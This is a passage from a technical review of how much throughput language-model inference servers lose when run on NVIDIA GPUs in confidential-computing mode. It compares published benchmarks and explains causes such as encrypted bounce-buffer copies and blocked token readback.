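Asad and Grunseid's paper gives two very different rates, 3.5 and 10 GB per second, without explaining the difference. The lower one is close to the H100 result, where a single core could encrypt only 3.36 GB per second. Yang, Sonji and Jog had fixed their CPU at 2.1 GHz, but clock speed alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between the two machines' encryption rates. An older encryption library that doesn't use the newest CPU instructions could explain much of it. Asad and Grunseid collected their data over several weeks with several software versions, so the 3.5 figure may come from an earlier setup. Because the setup can matter this much, the rate is worth measuring inside the pod.

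**Pinned or ordinary memory.** Programmers normally choose pinned memory for speed, since copies from ordinary memory need an extra step. Sato, Uranami and colleagues (2025), in *Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX*, found that ordinary memory reached only 50–75% of the pinned rate on a GPU without encryption. Pinned memory loses this advantage in confidential mode. The H100 study found the same speed for both, and suggested that the driver handles pinned memory through the slower unified-memory system. On the B300, ordinary memory was faster.

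Both results could be right, because the H100 study used driver version 550 and the B300 test used version 595. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA hasn't optimized the pinned path for confidential mode. Their rate of 15 GB per second is higher than a single core in the B200 server could encrypt, so either their CPU was faster or the driver used more than one core for ordinary memory. NVIDIA has changed its inference server, TensorRT-LLM, to replace some pinned memory with ordinary memory in confidential mode.

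**SWIOTLB or the driver's own buffers.** GPU copies appear to pass through shared memory that the NVIDIA driver allocates for itself, which Gu and colleagues describe, rather than through SWIOTLB, the guest kernel's allocator. Asad and Grunseid saw no GPU activity in SWIOTLB. They also traced the encryption library during an 8.25 GiB copy and found that it handled about 517 KB per call, roughly twice what one SWIOTLB allocation can hold. Verma and Drean, however, give SWIOTLB as an example of the shared memory that GPU copies pass through. If the direct evidence is right, reserving more SWIOTLB memory shouldn't speed up GPU copies.

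On the H100, the standard function for allocating GPU memory took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode, and the function for freeing it took 10.5 times as long. A server that reserves its GPU memory at startup largely avoids this overhead.

### Links between GPUs

With tensor parallelism, GPUs exchange results at every layer of the model, so both the bandwidth and the delay of NVLink can affect how long each token takes to generate. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s with NVLink encryption on and off. Encryption reduced bandwidth by 11–12% when the GPUs' dedicated copy engines moved the data and by 18% when their compute cores did.

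The paper also reports tests of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data among GPUs. In an all-reduce, where the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total, the rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. In an all-to-all exchange, where every GPU sends different data to every other, it fell from 149 to 130 GB per second. The paper gives the loss as 10% for both, but the losses calculated from these figures are 16% and 13%.

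Small messages slowed down more. The median time for a short write to another GPU roughly quadrupled, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would need 120 exchanges per decode step. If each exchange took 11 microseconds longer and none of the delay overlapped with other work, the step would take 1.3 milliseconds longer.

Verma and Drean found that protection added 10–15 microseconds to a small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption doesn't seem to be the main cause of this delay. They conclude that the GPU's firmware adds a fixed setup time to each exchange. Large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper, so encryption may account for some of the lost bandwidth.

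The short-write times on the B200 are also very close to the times for submitting a kernel, which were 3.45 and 15.7 microseconds. The test may therefore have measured mostly the time the CPU took to submit the command rather than the delay of the link. In that case, recording the exchanges in a CUDA graph should remove much of the delay, but neither study tested this separately.

The NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs can normally add up partial results as the data passes through. Hopper's confidential mode treats the switches as trusted and keeps this feature, but Blackwell's treats them as untrusted, so they can't read the data and the GPUs have to do the additions themselves. This may explain part of the 16% all-reduce loss, since the all-to-all exchange, which involves no addition, lost less.

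### Restricted timers and profilers

Confidential mode restricts the tools that developers use to find slow code, because precise timings could reveal information about protected data. Asad and Grunseid warn that CUDA's standard event timer can return negative durations, so they used a clock on the GPU or measured total running time instead. Unreliable timers can also slow the server, because some inference software times several versions of a GPU function at startup and keeps the one that appears fastest.

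NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, stops tracing GPU activity in confidential mode. A debugging mode restores tracing but adds overhead. Asad and Grunseid used this mode only to see where time was spent, and measured throughput in separate runs. Yang, Sonji and Jog used it for their H100 experiments, so their launch and copy times may differ from those of a production server.

An earlier test can also leave a GPU running at reduced speed while it still shows full utilization. In one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs, a workload had a 16% loss, which fell to 2% after a reboot. A single test on a server that has been running for a while could therefore greatly exaggerate the overhead.

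### Direct access with TDISP

Gu and colleagues describe how TDISP would give a GPU direct access to a confidential VM's private memory. The GPU first proves its identity and agrees on keys, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link then encrypts the traffic. The guest checks the evidence about the GPU and decides whether to accept the device. Once the guest accepts it, the CPU no longer has to encrypt data in software or copy it to a bounce buffer.

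With TDISP, copies should run much closer to their normal speed, and pinned memory should become useful again. Submissions should also speed up if preparing data for the bounce buffer causes much of their delay, but nobody has published a measurement. TDISP wouldn't change the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. It could help servers that pass data to other machines, because confidential mode currently prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly. The network card would also need to support TDISP.

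In mid-2026, the tested systems still could not transfer data without bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver 590 supported only bounce-buffer transfers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid, who used driver 595, wrote in June that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their setup.

Linux support was also incomplete. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first code for link encryption and device authentication. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed AMD's code for the next phase, in which the guest checks and accepts a device. Direct access to private memory comes in the phase after that. Intel's proposed code, *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, covered only link encryption. In May, Gao (2026), in *[tip*, added a supporting component for Intel's version to a kernel development branch.

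Kata may also have to change the order in which it launches GPU pods. Kardashevskiy (2024), in *[RFC,00/21] Secure VFIO, TDISP, SEV TIO*, described an early AMD prototype that could attach a device only after the VM had started, because attaching it sooner interfered with the encryption of the VM's initial memory. If the final version has the same restriction, Kata could no longer attach the GPU when it creates the VM.

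## Serving comparisons on a single GPU

Inference servers on one confidential GPU have lost from almost none to more than half of their throughput. Much of this variation comes from a small copy at the end of each decode step, when the CPU reads back the tokens the GPU has just generated. In confidential mode, this copy can delay the next step. Recent servers without a fix for this delay have mostly lost between 10% and 40% of their throughput, while the smallest losses with a fix are below 1%. All of these measurements come from plain confidential VMs.

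### Demonstrations in confidential Kata pods

Engineers have run language models on GPUs inside confidential Kata pods, but the published demonstrations don't show how fast the setup is. Red Hat demonstrated its vLLM-based AI Inference Server in such pods on both TDX and SEV-SNP.

Phoeniqs' *Advancing Confidential AI with Confidential Computing* describes a similar test from a joint project with IBM Research, on a machine with an AMD EPYC processor and an H100. The pod used a modified version of Kata 3.16.0 and ran two workloads: a short GPU program that adds two lists of numbers, and vLLM with IBM's small Granite 3.0 2B model. The only timing is in the boot log, where the guest kernel was still setting up a device 9.7 seconds after the kernel started.

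The VM results below are therefore the best available estimate of a running pod's speed.

### Early results on Hopper GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an H100 and an H200 with vLLM 0.5.4. The tests measured tokens per second with one request at a time, and requests per second with as many simultaneous requests as the server could handle. The table shows how much throughput fell with protection on.

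| Model | H100, one request | H100, full load | H200, one request | H200, full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | −0.1% | −0.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss below 7% for most queries, while its results section reports an average loss below 9%. The six single-request losses in the table average 4.8%. The H200 usually lost more performance than the H100, but the two machines also had different amounts of memory, so the GPU may not be the reason.

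On the H100, the added delay per token was similar for the two smaller models, at about 0.6 milliseconds for Llama 8B and 0.7 milliseconds for Phi-3, even though Phi-3 took almost twice as long per token to begin with. A mostly fixed delay would produce this pattern. Time to first token (TTFT) rose by 18–26% for these models, but that was only 5 to 11 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice.

The near-zero loss for the 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of low overhead because the model ran so slowly that an extra millisecond per token would barely affect throughput. Zhu and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits to fit them on one H100, which then generated only 2.5 tokens per second. Each token took about 400 milliseconds, although the GPU could have read the compressed weights from its memory in about 9. Large models do still seem to lose less, as Verma and Drean found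 a throughput loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B on a single H200.

### Larger losses on later servers

Two years later, Wang, Waqas and Smith found larger losses on an H100 in Google Cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Total throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral 7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they use the confidential server's throughput as the baseline. Their percentages therefore show how much extra capacity an operator would need to restore the original throughput.

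They also report that TTFT rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen, but this was mostly queueing time. They sent Mistral 10 requests per second, although the server could finish only about 1.5 per second in their other test. The average request waited 280 seconds for its first token without protection and 341 seconds with it. These figures reflect how much more slowly the confidential server worked through its backlog, not how much longer it took to process a prompt.

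In the other test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. The confidential Qwen server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. The unprotected server's throughput kept rising until 40 requests, when it reached 1.01 per second. With 32 requests, the median TTFT was therefore 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. With 40 or 50 requests, both servers were at their limits and TTFT differed by 9.7%.

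An operator who promises quick first tokens would have to keep the load on a confidential server below its new limit, so the number of users it can serve comfortably could fall by more than its maximum throughput does. Time to first token (TTFT) can also understate the overhead. For Mistral, TTFT was 19–23% lower with protection on at two of the lighter loads, although throughput was lower too.

*EnclaveX* shows even larger losses on an H200 under TDX. The test server ran Llama 3.1 8B on TensorRT-LLM 0.17, with 128-token prompts and answers. *EnclaveX* reports throughput overhead of 62.8% for the smallest batches, falling to 35.0% for the largest. These figures match the paper's latency results only if they also use the confidential server as the baseline. In that case, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 26–39%.

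With one request at a time, time to first token (TTFT) rose by 38% for the shortest prompts and 11% for prompts of 1,024 tokens. The EnclaveX software added no measurable overhead beyond that of an ordinary confidential VM. Attesting the CPU and GPU together took 1.16 seconds with the verification service on the same machine.

Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of at most 9% for the same model on the same type of GPU. Part of the difference is probably because the later test used a faster server with 8-bit weights. This made the decode steps shorter, so the same delay took up a larger share of each one. The way newer servers schedule work can also make the delay itself longer.

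All of these servers kept one model loaded. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found larger losses on an H100, but their server kept swapping models.

### How reading back a token stalls the GPU

In every inference server, a program on the CPU called the scheduler decides which requests go into each decode step. A simple scheduler works in strict order:

1. It prepares a step and submits it to the GPU.
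2. The GPU generates one new token for each request.
3. The scheduler copies the tokens back, checks which answers are complete, and prepares the next step.

The GPU is idle during the third stage. Newer servers avoid this by overlapping the two kinds of work. The scheduler fetches the tokens with an asynchronous copy, a command that returns immediately and finishes in the background. The scheduler can then prepare the next step while the GPU is still running the current one.

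In confidential mode, the data has to pass through an encrypted bounce buffer, and the asynchronous copy can become synchronous. Verma and Drean explain that the scheduler then waits in the copy call until the tokens arrive. It can't submit the next step until then, so the GPU sits idle. The copy is small, about 512 bytes in one test with 128 requests.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with SGLang, another widely used inference engine, on one B200.

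| Server | Overlap | Requests at a time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released SGLang, Qwen3-8B | On | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Released SGLang, Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Off | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Patched SGLang, Qwen2.5-72B | Restored by the patch | 1–32 | −0.2% to 0.6% |

Nemotron can't use overlap because part of its design depends on the result of the previous step before the next one can begin, so losing overlap could not have affected it.

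The Qwen3-8B results fit the explanation well. With 64 concurrent requests, the time per step rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, while GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% and power use from 687 to 543 watts. Utilization would have stayed high if extra work on the GPU itself had caused the slowdown.

The three tests used different models, which weakens the comparison. Nemotron's decode steps took 12 to 22 milliseconds, so a given delay would be a smaller share of them than of Qwen3-8B's steps. But the time added to each Nemotron step was nearly constant, at 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds, and the same delay would have reduced the Qwen3-8B server's throughput by only about 6%. Most of that server's 34–39% loss must therefore have another cause, most likely lost overlap.

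Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining delay to about 11 microseconds of encryption setup, but the delay they measured was roughly 30 times as long. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of language-model servers on confidential Blackwell GPUs, reports a similar gap in a separate vLLM test, 0.36 milliseconds per step with overlap off. It puts the setup time for a single copy at about 0.33 milliseconds, so one blocking copy per step would account for both results.

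### Moving the copy to another thread

The SGLang patch moves the readback to a separate worker thread. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler can prepare and submit the next step. The patch also stops the server from requesting pinned memory and corrects the timer the server uses to choose the fastest GPU functions.

Asad and Grunseid tested the patched server with a 72-billion-parameter model, which would probably have lost less performance than Qwen3-8B even without the patch. A single-GPU measurement in the same paper is better evidence of the patch's effect. The patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected server. Some loss can remain when prompts and answers are long. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

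### Turning overlap off

A simpler fix is to turn overlap off, which takes one command-line option in vLLM. *The Serialized Bridge* tested this on a B300 under TDX, with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 requests at a time.

| vLLM scheduling | Protection off (tokens/s) | Protection on (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With overlap (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Without overlap | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |

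The 1.2% loss is relative to an ordinary server that also runs without overlap. An ordinary server would normally run with overlap on, which makes it 9% faster. Compared with that faster server, the confidential server still loses 9.2% after the change. For a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the same option reduced the loss from 25% to 19%.

The researchers also wrote a 30-line patch that moves vLLM's readback to a worker thread. With 512 requests at a time, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unprotected server. That cut the loss from 17% to 8%. The patched server reached 92% of the unprotected server's throughput, which closes about half of the gap, although one table in the paper lists the patch as recovering up to 92% of the gap.

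The B300 test could not be repeated because access to the GPU ended. On an H200, the same idea made a confidential vLLM server 6–7% faster, so the method seems to work, though the exact gain on the B300 is uncertain.

In a profile of vLLM, nearly all of the extra time came from copies from the CPU to the GPU, not from the readback. Each decode step sent six small tables to the GPU. With protection on, each copy took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. These slower copies account for about 8.1 of the 8.7 milliseconds added to the step.

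Yet combining some of these copies in vLLM saved only one millisecond per step, and reusing the same memory saved nothing. Turning overlap off was the only change to settings or code in this group of tests that made a large difference.

The copies were probably waiting in a queue. In confidential mode, one program's copies to and from a GPU run one at a time, even if the program requests several at once. Copying a table to the GPU may therefore have to wait until the readback finishes. If so, the profile and the blocked readback reflect the same delay.

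*The Serialized Bridge* also rules out slow kernel submissions as the cause of this loss, whereas Asad and Grunseid blame them for a 33% loss in their own vLLM test. Both could be right, because slow submissions matter most when decode steps are short. Without protection, a decode step took about 21 milliseconds in *The Serialized Bridge* and 4.5 milliseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test.

### Comparing inference engines

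Verma and Drean ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with three engines: vLLM 0.22.0 as released, and versions of TensorRT-LLM and SGLang that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. Both adapted engines move the readback to a worker thread.

With eight requests at a time, vLLM lost 22% of its throughput on 128-token prompts and answers. It lost 11% on 8,192-token prompts with 512-token answers, probably because the GPU had more work for each request. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a loss in the same range, 14%, for the same model served by vLLM on a B300 with 128 requests.

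Verma and Drean give most of their other results as added time per token. Across their tests, which include servers with several GPUs, the smallest increase for an adapted engine was about 1%, which reduces throughput by about 1%. Under heavy load, vLLM took about 30% longer per token, which reduces throughput by 23%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so a difference of a percentage point or two means little.

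*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) found the opposite ranking on machines with AMD and Intel processors. When each server had a fixed set of requests to finish, vLLM's overhead was 1–13% and SGLang's was 3–66%. SGLang's releases still lacked the readback fix in June 2026, three months after the study appeared. Comparing the engines' overhead therefore requires knowing which versions were tested.

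Park and Thans also found that the overhead was often twice as large for total time per request as for throughput, because delays built up in the queue. Some common optimizations increased the overhead. Using PyTorch's compiler to combine GPU functions sped up both engines with protection off but slowed SGLang with protection on. Splitting long prompts into pieces, which lets a server continue other users' answers between pieces, also increased the overhead because each piece needs its own encrypted transfers.

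### Where the loss is largest and smallest

Faster GPUs tend to lose a larger share of their throughput. With the same software and workload, *The Serialized Bridge* reports a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and 26% on a B300. In a similar test on an H200, vLLM lost 11%. On faster hardware, the GPU's own work speeds up more than the copies do.

The loss also depends on the type of model. On the B300, two conventional models lost 13–14% and two mixture-of-experts models lost 25–28%. Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token, and the researchers also attribute part of the loss to extra small transfers in each step.

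Speculative decoding produced the largest losses. In this technique, a server predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks them together. This normally speeds up decoding, but it adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. If these figures measure added time per token, as most of theirs do, the throughput loss rose from 17–21% to about 41%.

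*The Serialized Bridge* reports its largest slowdown for a small GLM model using speculative decoding and serving one request at a time. The model took 2.42 times as long in confidential mode, a 59% loss of throughput. At other loads, it took as little as 1.3 times as long, a 23% loss. Operators who depend on speculative decoding should test whether it still helps in confidential mode.

A test under light load does not measure how much confidential computing reduces a server's maximum throughput. In the same study, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model received 1.19 requests per second, and its throughput was only 1.1% lower on the confidential server. Both servers could keep up with the requests, so they produced nearly the same number of tokens.

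### Moving the KV cache

Servers often save the KV cache from an earlier prompt so they don't have to process the same text again, for example when a user continues a conversation. If GPU memory runs out, they can move part of the cache to CPU memory and fetch it later. In confidential mode, both transfers pass through the slow encrypted path.

*The Serialized Bridge* tested a server on a B300 that had to fetch 1.1 GiB of cache for each request. TTFT rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode, then fell to 413 when the researchers turned off vLLM's overlap. The remaining 8-millisecond gap is surprisingly small, because at the copy speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, moving this much data should take about 100 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. The result is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

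Moving less data is a safer improvement. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM copied far more cache to CPU memory than it read back. The researchers changed vLLM to save only pieces of cache it had seen at least twice, which cut the data copied to CPU memory from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and TTFT from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Discarding the cache and processing the prompt again can even be faster than swapping the cache out and back. Park and Thans found that requests took up to 50% longer when the server swapped the cache than when it recomputed it.

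### Which releases include the fix

In 2026, the three main engines were at different stages of reducing the overhead. TensorRT-LLM already had the worker thread in the version that Verma and Drean tested. NVIDIA patched SGLang 0.5.12 with the fix for its own benchmark, and Asad and Grunseid found large losses on the unpatched 0.5.13 release. *The Serialized Bridge* had to add its own worker thread to vLLM 0.22.1. Verma and Drean were also working on vLLM and had reduced its overhead on Gemma by 40% in some experiments.

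The last column of the table comes from NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0* (2026), the August release notes for a platform that works with all three engines.

| Engine | Newest version in these tests | Fix included? | Version in Dynamo 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM | 1.3.0rc18 | Yes | 1.3.0rc22 |
| SGLang | 0.5.13.post1 | No, separate patch | 0.5.16 |
| vLLM | 0.22.1 | No | 0.26.0 |

The newer TensorRT-LLM version should still have the fix. For SGLang and vLLM, an operator can't confirm the fix from a higher version number alone and should look for the worker thread in the release's code or test the server directly.

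An operator can test whether the readback is still blocking the scheduler by running the same load with overlap on and then off, with protection on both times. Overlap should normally make the server faster, so if turning it off makes no difference or speeds the server up, the readback is probably still blocking the scheduler. The test works inside a Kata pod because the scheduler is part of the server's container image.

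## Serving comparisons on several GPUs

Large models split across several GPUs mostly lost 1–8% of their throughput in confidential mode with the readback fix, and up to about 15% when answers were short. Unmodified vLLM lost 27–57%. All of these results come from plain TDX VMs, although Kata pods can now use eight GPUs too.

### How the split determines the traffic

If a model is too large for one GPU, an operator can split it across several GPUs in different ways. Each way sends a different amount of data over NVLink, and Blackwell GPUs encrypt that data.

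Tensor parallelism normally needs two all-reduces per layer, in which the GPUs add up their partial results. Suppose a model has 80 layers and represents each token internally as 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 16 KB. A decode step for 32 requests processes 32 tokens, so each all-reduce carries about half a megabyte. In the prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, each all-reduce carries 131 MB, and all 160 carry 21 GB in total. Lower NVLink bandwidth therefore mainly affects prefill, while a fixed delay on each all-reduce mainly affects decode.

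Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. Each GPU holds some of the experts whole, and the server sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collects the results.

With data parallelism, each GPU has its own copy of all or part of the model and handles different requests. Servers for large mixture-of-experts models often use data parallelism for the attention part of each layer and expert parallelism for the rest, so that attention requires no traffic between GPUs.

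Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output on only once. Asad and Grunseid write that pipeline, expert and data parallelism "cost essentially nothing" in confidential mode. But they report no pipeline test, and one of their servers lost 11% with expert and data parallelism.

### MiniMax on eight and four GPUs

The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. The model ran on B200s with tensor parallelism and the patched version of SGLang. Prompts had 1,024 tokens, answers had 2,048, and the server handled 32 requests at a time.

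Asad and Grunseid ran this setting five times with protection on and five times with it off, then repeated the comparison in a second session. On eight GPUs, protection lowered median throughput by 3.6% in one session, from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second, and by 2.8% in the other. On four GPUs, it lowered throughput by 1.5%, from 2,458 to 2,420.

The four-GPU server was nearly as fast as the eight-GPU one, which matters more to an operator than the difference in overhead. In a single run with 64 requests, the confidential eight-GPU server produced 3,943 tokens per second. Two confidential four-GPU servers with 32 requests each should produce about 4,840, or 23% more, if they don't slow each other down.

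Single runs at other loads showed no measurable loss with one or eight requests, 3.4% with 16, and about 5% with 32 to 128. With one request, each decode step took only 5.8 milliseconds. Throughput would have fallen by almost a fifth if each of 120 exchanges per step had taken 11 microseconds longer, as a short write between GPUs did in the raw NVLink tests. Since there was no measurable loss, CUDA graphs probably remove most of the delay on small exchanges.

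### A nearly fixed delay per request

The loss depended strongly on answer length. The last column below shows the extra time the eight-GPU server needed to produce 32 answers, calculated from the throughput figures.

| Answer length (tokens) | Throughput loss | Added time per 32 answers (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% | 0.81 |
| 512 | 10.1% | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 7.0% | 0.97 |
| 2,048, single run | 1.1% | 0.28 |
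| 2,048, repeated runs | 2.8–3.6% | 0.73–0.95 |

Confidential mode added about 25 to 30 milliseconds to each request on this server regardless of answer length, except in the single run at 2,048 tokens, which is probably an outlier. The added time is therefore a smaller share of the total response time for longer answers.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted all-reduces in prefill, which happens only once per request. That would explain a fixed delay, but it doesn't fit their results for longer prompts. A prompt with four times as many tokens produces four times as much encrypted traffic, so the added time should have roughly quadrupled. In a separate series of single runs with 1,024-token answers, the added time was 0.71 seconds with 1,024-token prompts and 0.55 seconds with 4,096-token prompts. Run-to-run noise is too small to hide a fourfold increase.

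A delay that occurs once per request, regardless of the request's length, would fit the results better. Slow kernel submissions could cause such a delay. A prefill that CUDA graphs only partly cover can need hundreds of submissions, and each took about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid, however, observed higher GPU utilization with protection on, and they conclude that the GPUs were busy encrypting traffic rather than waiting for the CPU. But a GPU waiting for another GPU during an all-reduce also counts as busy, so high utilization doesn't rule out delays elsewhere.

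The advantage of using four GPUs is also less certain than the repeated runs suggest. With 256-token answers, the four-GPU server lost 15%, the same as the eight-GPU server.

### Long prompts with and without tensor parallelism

In another pair of tests, Asad and Grunseid varied the prompt length for two models that were split across GPUs in different ways. MiniMax ran on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for attention. Qwen3.5-397B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, ran on eight GPUs with data parallelism for attention. Both servers handled 32 requests at a time with 256-token answers. The added times are again for 32 answers.

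| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax, tensor-parallel attention: loss | Added time (s) | Qwen, data-parallel attention: loss | Added time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 | 2.2% | 0.5 |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 | 1.9% | 0.8 |

The percentages move in opposite directions because the added time grew for the MiniMax server but stayed near one second for the Qwen server. Qwen's total time for 32 answers rose from 9 to 42 seconds, so the added time became a smaller share of it. MiniMax's added time roughly quadrupled while its total time rose only from 7.5 to 18 seconds, so the share grew.

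Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to attention. With tensor parallelism, every extra prompt token adds to the encrypted all-reduces, whereas data-parallel attention has none. This is plausible but incomplete, because longer prompts also send more tokens to the experts, and that traffic should have grown on both servers. Qwen uses 17 billion parameters per token and MiniMax uses 6 billion, so Qwen may have had more computation to overlap with the traffic.

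One result from the main MiniMax test also conflicts with the trend. With eight-way tensor parallelism, 32k prompts, 2,048-token answers and 16 requests at a time, the server showed no measurable loss. If the extra delay from the four-GPU test had carried over, the loss would have been about 5%. The difference may be because the main test ran with SGLang's overlap and partial CUDA graphs on, while the prompt-length tests had both off.

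Data-parallel attention is still a sensible choice for long prompts because it removes encrypted traffic. How much it saves will be uncertain until someone tests the same model with and without it.

### NVIDIA's test of Qwen3.5-397B

NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on B300s, also with a patched version of SGLang. All answers had 1,024 tokens.

| Requests at a time | Loss, 1,024-token prompts | Loss, 8,192-token prompts |
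|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The post reports 98% of an unprotected server's performance in its subtitle, but "up to 98%" in its text. Only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less. The average loss was 3.9% (4.9% for the shorter prompts and 2.8% for the longer ones), so 96% would have been a fairer headline figure.

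The losses are smaller than the 8.3% that Asad and Grunseid found for this model with 8k prompts. The answers in their tests were a quarter as long, which probably explains much of the difference.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs it used, how it split the model across them or how many times it repeated the test. The 8-bit weights take up about 397 GB and a B300 has 288 GB of memory, so the server must have used at least two GPUs. The post lists TTFT among its metrics but gives no results for it, although a slower prefill would show up most clearly there.

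The baseline also ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. An operator who normally uses that option could lose more performance by switching to confidential mode than the table shows.

### Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM

Verma and Drean measured much larger losses for Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They ran it on eight B300s with tensor parallelism and vLLM 0.21, which lacked the readback fix. With one short request at a time, each token took 118% longer and throughput fell by 48%. With 32 long requests, each token took 49% longer and throughput fell by 30%.

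They also compared a four-way split with an eight-way one on the same machine.

| Requests at a time | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

Verma and Drean attribute the gap to the fixed delay on every exchange, since splitting a model across more GPUs requires more exchanges. They recommend running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy when users need fast answers.

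Such large losses don't seem inherent to the hardware, because MiniMax also ran with eight-way tensor parallelism and showed no measurable loss with one request at a time. The two tests used different models and GPUs, but the software probably explains most of the difference, because SGLang had the readback fix and several other changes for confidential mode. Verma and Drean also compared engines on Kimi. Their smallest increase in time per token was about 1%, with an adapted engine such as TensorRT-LLM and a model larger than Gemma 4 31B, presumably Kimi.

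### Hopper and Blackwell

Verma and Drean suggest allowing for about 14% overhead on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell when planning capacity for vLLM under heavy load.

They attribute the difference mainly to slower kernel submissions in Blackwell VMs with several GPUs and to the loss of multicast, which lets the NVSwitch chips add up partial results. Some GPU functions switch to slower versions without multicast, even if they use it for only a small part of their work. NVIDIA's patches for SGLang let one such function, which combines an all-reduce with the next operation, run without multicast.

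The Hopper and Blackwell results aren't directly comparable because the Hopper runs with vLLM used Gemma, while the eight-GPU Blackwell runs used Kimi. Hopper's lower overhead also comes partly from weaker protection, since it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. For an operator worried about someone tapping the hardware, the 14% and 25–30% figures are the overheads of different levels of protection.

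### Noise and commercial interests

Asad and Grunseid estimate that single runs vary by about two percentage points. In the setting they repeated, separate single runs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, while the repeated runs gave about 3%. Even the repeated runs leave some doubt about whether four GPUs lose less than eight, because the losses, 1.5% and 2.8%, differ by less than two single runs often do.

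The figures from Verma and Drean come mostly from single runs and vary more. The eight-GPU Kimi server loses 48% with four requests at a time in one of their tables and 57% in another. This variation doesn't undermine the main finding, because noise could not plausibly turn a 3% loss into a 30% one. But a claim such as "1% overhead" should be read as "too small to measure in a single run".

All of these serving results come from companies that sell protected computing or the GPUs for it. Their bias is more likely to show in the settings they chose than in the measurements. For example, Asad and Grunseid base their headline figure on 2,048-token answers, which they call realistic, but a service that classifies documents or answers in a sentence or two would be closer to the 14% end of their range.

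Few independent tests cover several GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) covers only training, and uses custom encryption code to imitate confidential mode on several GPUs. On a single H100, training times under this imitation were within 1.3% of those in real confidential mode for two language models, but differed by 13–16% for two image models.

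Training on real confidential GPUs has lost more throughput than well-configured inference, because the GPUs exchange much more data during training. The loss was 10–19% in the tests by Asad and Grunseid and 18–32% in those by Verma and Drean.

### Serving across machines

Large services often run prefill and decode on separate machines so that a long prompt doesn't delay other users' answers and the operator can add capacity for each phase separately. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) describes the main drawback, which is that the user has to wait for the KV cache that prefill produces to reach the decode machine before generation can continue.

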